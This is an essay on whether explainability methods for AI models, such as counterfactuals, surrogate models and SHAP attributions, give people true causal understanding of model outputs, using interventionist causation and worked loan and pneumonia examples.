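# Whether explainability of AI models gives human users causal understanding of their outputs

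## Explanations of AI outputs and what counts as a cause

An AI model is explainable if someone can produce an account of its outputs for the people who use it or are affected by it. Such models already inform medical diagnoses, loan decisions and judgements about whether an offender will reoffend, so a patient, a borrower or a defendant can have good reason to ask why the model gave one output rather than another. It is often easy to get an answer, but much less clear whether the answer gives that person a true belief about what caused the output. That depends partly on what one means by a cause.

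### What a trained model is, and why it is opaque

A trained model is a mathematical function whose numerical settings, called parameters, come from data. A loan model takes inputs such as income, age and debt and returns a score. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets how much each input counts by repeatedly adjusting the parameters until the outputs fit a large number of past cases well. In a neural network, the design behind most current AI, the inputs pass through layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, sums the products, applies a simple function and passes the results on. Large language models, which generate text a small piece at a time, are neural networks with billions of parameters or more.

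Anyone who holds the model's files can print every one of these numbers, but the model can still be opaque in the sense Baron (2023) uses in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, which is that no one understands why it returns its outputs. Part of the difficulty is size. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, points out that researchers can trace a network's computation exactly, but that a person can't take in billions of small steps, so researchers need a way to group the steps into a few larger variables that mean something to people. The other part is that no programmer chose the parameters for a reason, so the code has no comments explaining them.

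Researchers began working on explainability to close this gap. Their working hypothesis, according to Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), was that people who use more transparent systems will understand them better and therefore trust them. Wachter and colleagues, in a 2018 paper that Baron discusses, set more specific goals. An explanation should help a person understand why a decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and show what would have to change for them to get a better result next time.

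Researchers have tried several kinds of explanation. An input attribution gives each input variable a score for its contribution to the output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, as in "with 4,000 more in savings, you would have got the loan". Language models can also write explanations of their own outputs, either as reasoning text before the answer or as a justification after it. Interpretability research, which studies how trained models work, produces accounts of which parts of a network carry out which steps. Each of these appears to answer a "why" question, but it may not identify a cause.

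### Interventions and causes

The most widely used framework for saying what a cause is comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. Its basic tool is the structural causal model: a set of variables, plus equations that state how each variable depends on its immediate causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. With the igniter pressed and the meat in place, three variables are enough:

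- Gas level = 3
- Flame = Gas level
- Cooking = Flame

Here 3 stands for high gas, a high flame and well-done meat, and 1 for low gas, a low flame and rare meat. All three variables currently equal 3.

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the system's workings intact. Intervening on the flame means replacing its equation with Flame = 1. In the encyclopedia's example, someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, so the flame no longer depends on the gas. Solving the equations again gives Gas level = 3, Flame = 1, Cooking = 1. The intervention affects the cooking but not the gas level. A person who saw a low flame would infer that the gas was low, unless they had set the flame themselves.

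The same calculation determines whether counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different, are true. For this grill, "If the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare" is true, but "If the meat had been rare, the gas would have been low" is false, because setting Cooking to 1 leaves the gas at 3.

Only some ways of changing a variable count as interventions. Suppose an experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing, but the act of treating them speeds their recovery. The experimenter changed who took the drug, and recovery changed too, but not because of the drug. Woodward's conditions, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, exclude such cases by requiring that the intervention alone fix the variable and that any effect it has on the outcome go through that variable.

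Woodward then defines a direct cause in terms of interventions. Relative to a chosen set of variables, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while all the other variables in the set stay fixed at some value. Critics have called this definition circular because an intervention is itself a kind of cause. The definition still provides a test that one can carry out, although, according to the encyclopedia, it rules out reducing causes to something else.

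The clause about holding other variables fixed does real work. Let X be an input to a small network, Z an activation (a number computed inside the network while it processes an input) and Y the output, with these equations:

- Z = 2X
- Y = 6X − 3Z

Changing X from 1 to 0 leaves Y at 0, because the two routes from X to Y cancel. Someone who changed only the input X and watched only the output Y would conclude that X does nothing. But if Z is held at 2, the same change in X lowers Y from 0 to −6. So X is a direct cause of Y relative to the set that includes Z, but not relative to the set that contains only X and Y. Whether something is a direct cause of a model's output therefore depends on which variables one chooses to consider.

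A neural network fits this framework unusually well. Karimi treats the network itself as a structural causal model, in which the equations determine the values of the layers and the output, and the input is set from outside. Interventions that would be expensive or unethical in medicine are easy to make on a network. For example, someone can enter a different income, run the model again and read the new score.

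### Three causal questions

People who ask why a model rejected a loan application may want to know any of three things:

- What in the input, or in the network, caused the model to give this output?
- What causes what in the world that the model describes?
- What could this person do to get a different result?

The answers can differ even when they all mention the same variable. Raising the income figure in the application file while leaving every other entry unchanged tests whether income caused the output. In life, a higher income may come with a new job in another suburb and a larger mortgage, so several inputs would change together, and how they change together is a fact about society. An input can also cause a rejection without being something the applicant can change, as with age.

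Baron draws much the same distinctions and takes causal understanding of a model to concern the model's own causal structure. Karimi groups the questions slightly differently, treating "Why are most successful applicants male?" as a question about the world but putting "How can I change my loan rejection?" with "Why did the model make this decision?" That grouping seems unhelpful here, because a user can have a good plan for getting the loan next year and still be wrong about what caused this year's rejection.

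The best-known case of confusing the model with the world comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

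This was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Without hospital care, their risk of dying would have been much higher than average.

The project also trained neural networks, which were its most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input variable a weight anyone can read. The team still decided to use logistic regression on patients. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could fix it by changing one negative weight. Caruana and colleagues say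 that they could have repaired the neural networks too, but they worried that the networks might contain similar errors that nobody had found. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks would then recommend sending them home.

The worry looks justified in hindsight. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate but still readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It showed the asthma pattern again, and it also lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, probably for a similar reason. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe that the 1990s network had learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease that they did not know about at the time, but this is an inference,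 since no one had observed those patterns in the network itself.

By Woodward's test, the asthma entry in a patient's record was a cause of the logistic regression model's low risk score, because changing it from "yes" to "no" and leaving everything else the same raises the predicted risk. An explanation that reports this is correct. But a doctor who concludes from it that asthma protects people against pneumonia is wrong, because it describes the model, not the disease. A hospital that sent asthmatics home on that basis would have taken away the treatment that was keeping them alive. Caruana and colleagues warn that although their readable models accurately explain their own predictions, those predictions rest on correlation, and that adding or removing input variables before retraining would change some of the remaining terms.

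Whether explanations give people causal understanding of a model's outputs is a question about the model. An explanation of the asthma score can give readers that understanding in full without teaching them anything about pneumonia.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it was hard to believe. An explanation that listed only age and blood pressure would have troubled no one, and might have been false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model's answer is correct.

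It is easy to build a system that explains a model's outputs convincingly but not necessarily accurately. A separate text generator trained on explanations that people have written will give fluent, sensible reasons for the model's outputs, but nothing guarantees that those reasons reflect what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think this can be worse than no explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation of it, and assumes it describes the model's actual reasoning.

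An explanation can improve users' decisions without helping them understand what caused the model's outputs. In one thought experiment, a system is supposed to highlight the words that mattered to a model, but it highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible and to distrust it when they don't, so their decisions improve. This is useful, but they have learned nothing about why the model gave any of its outputs.

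Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions of an explanation should not be used to measure its faithfulness, because people who could already tell how the model worked would not need the explanation. It is less clear what should replace those opinions. One common test deletes the words that an explanation ranks as most important and checks whether the output changes, which is a crude intervention on the input. Another treats the explanation as a small model and checks whether it gives the same outputs as the original. Matching outputs are weaker evidence about causes than they may seem, since two programs can sort a list into the same order by quite different steps.

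Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that no explanation simpler than the model can be faithful in every case, because simplifying loses information, so researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs. Researchers have not settled how to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rely on indirect measures built on different assumptions, and that the conclusions about faithfulness can vary with the task and the model. Language models have increased the need for a good measure, because their explanations of themselves are plausible by default, according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024).

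Miller argues that showing a person the full chain of causes from input to output, even a perfectly faithful one, is causal attribution and not necessarily explanation. A specialist might work out an explanation from it, but for most AI models a lay user could not, however well the designers presented it. People rarely want all the causes. They ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect one or two causes that account for the difference. This can make explaining easier, because the explainer can leave out the causes that the two cases share. But people often ask only "why was I rejected?" and leave the comparison unstated, so the designer has to find out, or guess, whether they mean "instead of accepted" or "instead of my neighbour".

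## How understanding differs from having an explanation

Explainability is a property of a model and the tools that come with it, while understanding is a property of a person. If a bank's loan model prints three accurate reasons with every decision, the model is explainable even if no applicant reads them. If two applicants read the same three reasons, one may learn what to expect from the model next time while the other only remembers the wording.

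Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, uses the term "causability", by analogy with usability, for the human side of explainability. Engineers test how usable software is by giving it to particular people with a particular job to do. Similarly, causability is how well an explanation lets a given expert, in a given setting, understand what caused a result. Holzinger wants to use measures of causability to judge the quality of explanations.

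Holzinger's examples come from medicine, where a model may classify a tissue sample and produce a heatmap highlighting the areas that counted most. A pathologist who sees a bright patch may still want to know what would have happened if the cells there had been slightly bigger. Holzinger wants interfaces that let experts ask such "what if" questions and that keep checking whether the expert has understood, as a human colleague does by watching the other person's face. Holzinger also proposes comparing the model's decision paths with a decision tree based on experts' own reasoning. That comparison tests whether the model agrees with doctors but doesn't measure how well doctors understand the model.

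Usability studies often measure users' satisfaction. Satisfaction would be a poor measure of causability, since a doctor can be satisfied with a heatmap and still misunderstand why the model classified the sample as cancerous.

### True beliefs about causes

Baron has an argument for why satisfaction is not enough. It runs roughly as follows:

1. One goal of explainable AI is to help people understand why a model gave its output.
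2. A person understands why something happened only if they believe that some particular thing caused it, and the belief is true.
3. An explanation can leave people feeling that they understand without giving them any such belief.
4. So explanations have to contain accurate information about causes, however much people like them.

Baron distinguishes genuine understanding from perceived understanding, the feeling that one understands. An explanation may feel right because it is familiar or gives the reader a clear plan of action, but neither makes it true. Baron therefore wants designers to certify their explanations by checking that the information in them fits a worked-out account of what a cause is, in Baron's case the interventionist one. A company that can't do this may also struggle to show that it has respected a legal right to an explanation.

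According to Baron, philosophers generally accept the second step. They disagree about whether true beliefs about causes are enough for understanding. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the example of someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth. This person has a true belief about a cause, but can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. Páez concludes that they know why the earth is warming but don't understand why. Baron has a similar view, and holds that people with genuine understanding can also draw correct inferences about similar cases.

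The last step of Baron's argument is less secure than it looks, because people can learn about causes without being given an explanation. Páez, drawing on the philosopher Peter Lipton, gives the examples of mechanical models of the planets and of adjusting a lever to see what else moves. Similarly, a borrower who tries different numbers in a bank's online loan calculator may form true beliefs about the model even if the reasons it prints are wrong. Baron's argument therefore supports a narrower claim, that an explanation has to be accurate if it is the person's only source of information, as it usually is for someone who has just opened a rejection letter.

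In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez raises a more basic doubt about whether a neural network contains any causes at all. Its steps are mathematical operations in which nodes pass numbers to one another, whereas colliding particles exchange energy and momentum. This difference would matter for theories that define causes by physical processes, but not for the interventionist theory, because someone can set an input to a new value and see the output change. Páez does not fully endorse the interventionist theory for machine learning, but agrees that it suits the field better than the physical theories.

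Causal understanding also comes in degrees. In Baron's terms, a person has partial causal understanding if they correctly identify at least one of the input variables that caused the model to give this output rather than another. They have full causal understanding if they correctly identify all of them and misidentify none. Suppose that a loan model calculates, in thousands,

score = income − 2 × debt

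and approves anyone who scores 20 or more. The model also receives the applicant's postcode but ignores it. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 10, so the model rejects the application. An income of 50 would have brought the score to 20, and so would a debt of 10, which makes both income and debt causes of the rejection.

An applicant who blames only the debt has partial causal understanding. So does one who blames the debt and the postcode, since Baron's definition of partial understanding does not exclude mistakes. An applicant who blames only income and debt has full causal understanding. Yet even this applicant may not be able to tell whether an income of 43 and a debt of 12 would be enough. They wouldn't be, because the score would be 19. Baron also expects someone who genuinely understands to be able to make such inferences. To make them, the applicant has to know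 roughly how much each variable counts, as well as which variables are causes.

### Whether a false account can give understanding

Real models are much more complicated than this one. Researchers often explain them by building a surrogate, a simpler model such as a short decision tree or a linear formula, and fitting it to the original model's outputs. Because a surrogate is simpler, it can't be faithful to the original in every case. Some critics conclude that surrogates only offer rationalisations, plausible stories about a system that works in some other way.

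Páez accepts that surrogates are false but defends them on the grounds that scientists understand a great deal through models they know to be false. A standard example is the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, although real molecules take up space and do attract one another. Someone who uses the law at ordinary pressures will still correctly predict that halving a gas's volume at constant temperature roughly doubles its pressure. Páez's own examples include the subway map, whose designers deliberately get the distances and the positions of the tunnels wrong but have to get the lines, stations and intersections right. Páez calls such models "true enough", a phrase taken from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and whether a model is true enough depends on what someone wants it for.

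Understanding why something happened seems to require a true explanation. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines someone who believes that vandals burned down their house when the real cause was faulty wiring. This person clearly doesn't understand why the fire happened. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who investigates a collapsed bridge using Newtonian physics, which is strictly speaking false. It would be odd to say the engineer can't understand why the bridge fell.

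Both judgements seem right, and they are compatible. The engineer's theory of motion is false, but the engineer can still be right that, say, a corroded bolt brought the bridge down, and that the bridge would have stood with a sound bolt. The homeowner is wrong about what would have made a difference, since keeping the vandals away would not have saved the house. So an account can be false in many respects and still give people causal understanding, provided it is right about which changes would have led to a different outcome. Baron's argument requires only this, so the bridge is not a counterexample to it.

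Páez has two further reasons for not insisting on truth. The first is that many claims about what would have happened cannot be checked, because they rest on theories that nobody can finally confirm. This is a fair point about the climate or the economy, but it has much less force for an AI model, because anyone with access to the model can change the input and run it again. The second is that many different settings of a network's parameters would fit the training data about equally well, so that, according to Páez, no one can verify which of them produced a given output. This seems wrong for anyone who holds the model's files, because the files contain the settings that the model used.

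Whether a surrogate gives causal understanding depends on how well it predicts the model's output when an input changes. Suppose researchers don't know the loan formula above and fit a small decision tree to the model's past outputs. In this town, nearly everyone in the north earns well and owes little, so the tree's only rule is to approve applicants with a northern postcode. It might match the loan model on 95 per cent of past applicants. Someone who relies on the tree will usually predict the right result but wrongly believe that the postcode decides it. If they change only the postcode on an application, the tree's output changes but the loan model's does not.

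The surrogate therefore has to match the model both on ordinary cases and when someone changes one input and holds the others fixed. Researchers can aim for this by fitting the surrogate to the model's outputs on inputs they have deliberately altered. But altering inputs one by one produces combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Karimi points out that the surrogate may capture arbitrary behaviour in such cases.

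Páez sets three conditions for a good surrogate. It has to fit the original model closely enough, its users have to know where it fails, and its intended audience has to be able to follow it. The comparison with science looks weakest on the second condition. Physicists know that the ideal gas law breaks down at high pressures and have better equations to use there, but a borrower who receives a simple decision tree seldom knows where it fails.

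### What people who understand can do

If understanding includes knowing what would happen in other cases, researchers can test for it by giving people tasks. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose treating understanding as a set of abilities, which they sort into six clusters and illustrate with an AI system that ranks job applicants.

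| Ability | Example from hiring |
|---|---|
| Recognising | The hiring manager sees that "10" is April's place in the ranking |
| Assessing | April can judge whether her rejection was appropriate |
| Predicting | A job consultant can tell in advance that the system will rank April well |
| Intervening | April can change her application so that she ranks higher |
| Explaining | Someone can say which inputs mattered and how the system combined them |
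| Designing | A developer can specify the parts of a suitable system and how they fit together |

Abilities further down the table tend to be harder to acquire, although Speith and colleagues don't treat the order as strict. They also don't think every explanation should aim for the bottom row. April doesn't need to be able to design a hiring system to find out whether one treated her unfairly.

One objection is that abilities result from understanding but are not understanding itself. A person may understand a system well but be unable to put it into words. Speith and colleagues largely grant this, and reply that they want a useful way to specify and measure understanding, not a definition of it. Another objection is that people could pass the tests without understanding, by repeating a memorised explanation or by guessing when there are only a few possible outputs. Speith and colleagues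 answer that parroting doesn't count as explaining, nor guessing as predicting. A researcher can detect both by asking people to rephrase the explanation or to predict the output for a range of altered cases. Speith and colleagues would not accept people's own reports that they understand, because people can feel that they understand without having the abilities.

Some of the six abilities are better evidence of causal understanding than others. Someone who sees an image classifier label a photograph of a person as an animal can tell that it is wrong without knowing why it made the mistake. Speith and colleagues note that people can learn to predict a system just by watching its inputs and outputs, without causal knowledge. The person who relies on the postcode tree does this. Intervening is a better test, since anyone who advises rejected applicants to move north will find that moving doesn't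 help.

But people can also intervene successfully with very little understanding. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) separates comprehension ("knowing that") from enabledness ("knowing how"), each of which can range from shallow to deep. One of its examples is a short program that prints a song about 99 bottles on a wall. The program repeats the same few lines, lowering a counter by one each time, until the counter reaches zero. A learner with shallow comprehension knows that the lines repeat as long as the counter is above zero. With deeper comprehension, the learner sees that the repeated lines change the counter that controls whether they run again, and may also notice that the program will print "1 bottles" near the end. Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, but to correct "1 bottles", the learner has to be able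 to rearrange the program.

A student can change 99 to 77 with hardly any idea of how the program works. A loan applicant who reads "pay off 5,000 and you will be approved" is in a similar position. The advice is correct in the example above, because the repayment lowers the debt from 15,000 to 10,000. But the applicant may not know that 10,000 more in income would have done just as well, or that the same repayment wouldn't help a neighbour with the same income who owes 30,000. Buschmeier and colleagues think that comprehension and enabledness depend on each other, and that complex actions usually need some comprehension. Simple actions may not, so a successful second application is weak evidence that the applicant understood the first rejection.

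### Explainable AI as causal modelling

Karimi also arrives at causes, but starts from the disorder among explanation methods. Researchers have produced so many methods that there are now surveys of the surveys, and they disagree about how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Many blame the lack of a correct answer to compare explanations with. Karimi argues that the correct answer is the true causal model of the system in question, although it can be very hard to find, and concludes that explainable AI is causal modelling in disguise.

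Karimi sorts the field's aims into six questions, two each about the data, the model and the individual decision. Each pair has something that a correct answer must get right.

| About | Questions | What the answer has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| The data | What explains the pattern in the data? What factors produced it? | What people observe, and what generated it |
| The model | How does it turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal parts work? | What interventions would do |
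| The decision | Why this output for this input? Why would a different input have led to a different output? | What would have happened in this case |

Karimi then offers two theorems. The sufficiency theorem is that anyone with full access to the true structural causal model can answer all six questions accurately and completely, under standard assumptions such as no unmeasured common causes. The proof takes the questions in turn. The model's equations and the probabilities of its outside conditions together determine what people will observe and what any intervention would do. For a particular case, one works out the outside conditions from what happened, changes the input, and solves the equations again. The necessity theorem is that any model that differs from the true one, even in a single equation, will give a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions.

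These results are less surprising than they sound. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model's prediction, so having that model is enough by definition. The necessity theorem assumes that any two different causal models yield different answers to at least one of the six questions. Given the definition, this assumption amounts to the theorem. Karimi expects the charge of tautology and replies that the point is to set a target. Researchers compare classifiers with the best one theoretically possible, even though they rarely have it, and they could use the true causal model the same way.

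That seems a reasonable use for an ideal, but it doesn't show that people need a complete causal model to understand an output. The necessity theorem applies to answering all six questions correctly, while a rejected applicant usually asks only one or two. Someone who knows the formula "income − 2 × debt" can answer those without knowing why people in the north earn more. Karimi accepts that the causal detail people need depends on their purpose, and that explanations based on correlation may be enough for spotting patterns or anomalies.

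Karimi also reports an objection from the study of human reasoning. People tend to think about the physical world in terms of objects and forces, and ask questions such as "what if this object hadn't been there?" Such thinking is awkward to express with a fixed set of variables and equations, so even a correct causal model may not be in a form that people can think with.

### When the exact causal model is available

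According to Karimi, causal models of the world are hard to find largely because investigators may miss a common cause, have too few cases, or find several causal structures that fit the same observations. These problems do not arise for a trained network whose files are available, because its computation graph lists every step of its calculation and shows which numbers feed into which others. The graph is an exact causal model of the network. It gives the result of changing any input or any number computed along the way, and it is as faithful as an explanation can be.

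A complete record of a model's calculations is close to useless to a person. A network with a billion parameters typically performs about a billion multiplications for each small piece of text it processes. Reading them at one per second, without sleep, would take about 32 years. Someone who finished would have read a true statement about every cause of the output, but would probably still be unable to say which word in the input made the difference.

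Some philosophers would still count the list as an explanation. In a paper that Páez discusses, Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argue that listing a network's weights and connections, together with the input values, can explain why it classified an image as it did. They say that added complexity may make an explanation harder to understand but doesn't stop it from being an explanation. Páez objects that the list gives many particular facts about one network but nothing general, and that no one can make sense of the weights in terms of the original inputs. The dispute is partly about the word "explanation", but if Erasmus and colleagues are right, an explanation can be true and complete and still leave its reader with almost no understanding.

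Baron's certification wouldn't detect the problem, because the causal information in the graph is accurate. A test of abilities would, since the reader couldn't predict anything. But someone with the files and a computer would get a perfect score on that test, because they could answer any "what if" question about the network by making the change and running it again. So would someone who consulted an infallible oracle. Speith and colleagues mention a similar worry about people who leave the mental work to a reliable tool. The natural remedy is to ask people for predictions before they run the model.

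Running the model can still help people understand it. After fifty trials with the loan model, someone may notice that each thousand of debt counts twice as much as a thousand of income, and can then predict cases they have never tried. Páez doubts this kind of learning because the generalisations rest on few cases, and thinks that real counterfactual reasoning requires knowing how the model works. The doubt seems justified for inputs very unlike those tried. You may learn little from fifty trials with ordinary borrowers about what the model does with a millionaire. But trials close to an applicant's own case are probably enough if they want to know why the model turned them down.

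In a simple case, grouping the steps into larger variables, as Karimi recommends, loses nothing that an applicant would care about. Suppose that the loan model is a small network with two internal steps:

- A = income − debt
- B = income − 3 × debt
- score = (A + B) / 2

This simplifies to income − 2 × debt. The short formula correctly predicts the effect of every possible change to income or debt. But it leaves out A and B, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if an engineer directly set A to 45 inside the network. For the rejected applicant, B is −5, so the score would rise to 20. An applicant has no use for that information, but it might help an engineer who has to repair the network.

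A large network may not have such a short summary, because its steps are not all linear and the effect of one input often depends on the values of many others. A summary small enough to hold in mind will usually be right only for some inputs and some changes, so it has to be tested in the same way as a surrogate. Karimi adds that there is no single correct way to choose the larger variables. A borrower already understands income and age, but a pathologist can't interpret the individual pixels of a tissue image. An explanation for the pathologist has to use something like cell size, and then someone has to show that the network computes with cell size.

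## Whether scores of input importance identify causes

Input attributions, which score the importance of a model's inputs, are quick to read. The scores form a short list of numbers for a loan application and a heatmap, called a saliency map, for an image. A rejected borrower who sees a large negative number next to "debt" and a zero next to "income" may well conclude that the debt caused the rejection and income had no effect. Whether this is right depends on how the method calculates the scores.

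### How SHAP calculates a score

One of the most widely used methods is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on a formula from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the inputs as the team and the output as the winnings. It adds the inputs one at a time and records how much the average output changes as each one joins. An input's score is its average change over all possible orders of joining:

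φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the average output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Most models can't run with an input missing, so the most common version of SHAP "removes" an input by replacing its actual value with values drawn from a baseline, such as the training data, and averaging the outputs.

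Two models, AND and OR, each take two inputs that are either 0 or 1. The AND model returns 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the OR model returns 1 if at least one is. In the baseline, each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both actual inputs are 1.

| Inputs kept at 1 | Average output of AND | Average output of OR |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| One | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

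In the AND model, the first input added raises the average by 1/4 and the second raises it by 1/2. Each input is added first in half of the orders, so each scores (1/4 + 1/2) / 2 = 3/8. In the OR model, the first input added raises the average by 1/4 and the second doesn't change it, so each input scores 1/8.

In the AND model, switching either input to 0 while leaving the other alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, a much bigger effect than the input's score of 3/8. In the OR model, the same change has no effect because the other input is still 1, even though both inputs have positive scores.

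A user can't read 3/8 as "this input mattered" and 1/8 as "it didn't", because an input can have the same score in two models that respond differently when it is switched off. A third model, for example, returns 1 if both inputs are 1 and 2/3 otherwise. Its average output is 3/4, its output here is 1, and each input scores 1/8, as in the OR model. Switching off one input lowers this model's output to 2/3 but leaves the OR model's at 1. Someone who sees only the output, the average and both scores can't tell which of these two models produced them.

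### How a cause can score zero

When a model has only one input, that input's SHAP score is the output minus the average output. Suppose x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the model returns x. At x = 0, the output and the average output are both 0, so the score is zero, even though raising x to 1 would raise the output by 1. A model that returns −x also gives x = 0 a score of zero, but the same change would lower its output by 1.

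The same thing can happen to a loan applicant. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that an input's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The earlier loan model, score = income − 2 × debt, approves anyone at 20 or above, so it rejects the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, who scores 10. If the bank's applicants have an average income of 40 and an average debt of 8, their average loan score is 24. SHAP assigns the whole difference, −14, to debt and nothing to income. But with an income of 50 and the same debt, the applicant would have got the loan. An applicant who trusts the SHAP scores has partial causal understanding at best, since they miss one of the two causes.

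If the bank instead compares the applicant with people whose average income is 50 and average debt is 10, income and debt score −10 each, even though the model and the applicant are the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method rests on choices like this one, and they want researchers to report the choices along with the scores.

### Two ways of removing an input

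Lundberg and Lee originally defined removal differently, with the missing inputs taking values typical of cases that share the known ones. If only an applicant's northern postcode is known, for example, the method draws the missing income from the incomes of northern applicants. Scores defined this way are called conditional Shapley values. They are hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee approximated them by assuming that the inputs are independent, which means drawing the missing values from the baseline without regard to the known ones.

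Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is right and the original, conditional definition is wrong. In their example, the model returns its first input and ignores its second, but the two are always equal in the data, with 0 and 1 equally likely. When both are 1, the conditional method gives each input a score of 1/4, because learning the second input reveals the first. The approximation gives the first input 1/2 and the second 0. Likewise, the conditional method could give a high score to a postcode that the loan model never uses.

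Janzing and colleagues call the second method interventional because it calculates what happens when someone sets some inputs by hand and lets the others vary as usual. It requires no knowledge of what causes what in society. Its only causal assumption is that the model's inputs cause its output, which is true of any model. This argument seems right for questions about the model.

However, the interventional method shares a problem with surrogates, because it runs the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which two inputs are always equal in the data. Someone could change the model's outputs for unequal inputs, and so change the scores, without changing the output for any real case.

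Neither method's scores describe the world outside the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and several other methods give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose that sunlight distorts a thermometer's readings and a second sensor measures only the distortion. A good model of the temperature subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading alone gives no information about the temperature, but it is a cause of the model's output, so a non-zero score is correct as long as nobody takes it for a finding about the temperature. Calculating scores that describe the world requires a causal model of the world, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) calculates its scores from one.

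### The impossibility theorem

SHAP has many rivals. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. LIME fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input and uses its weights as scores. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

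scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that an entire class of methods is unreliable for questions about what would happen if an input changed. The class contains every method with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline, Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].
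- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP, in its interventional version, and integrated gradients have both properties. The gradient and LIME don't.

The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the actual input. For algorithmic recourse, the question is whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. For spurious inputs, it is whether the output responds to an input at all, for instance to a watermark on an X-ray. Specificity is the probability that the user correctly keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that they correctly reject it when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures, for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem is that, whatever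 rule the user follows,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, and one who always picks the second hypothesis gets 0 and 1. "No better than random guessing" here means that no rule for reading the scores can guarantee more than these users achieve. It does not mean that the scores mislead people half the time on ordinary models.

The proof relies on the scores' dependence on the model's behaviour far from the case in question. We can extend the earlier example, in which the model returns x, by letting x also be 10, with all four values equally likely. If the model returns −4 at x = 10, its average output is −1 and its score at x = 0 is +1. A model that returns −x near zero and −4 at x = 10 has the same score, even though its output falls as x increases near zero and the first model's output rises. Changing the output at x = 10 can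 give either model any score at x = 0.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user cares about, and that the possible models include ones that bend in this way. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't.

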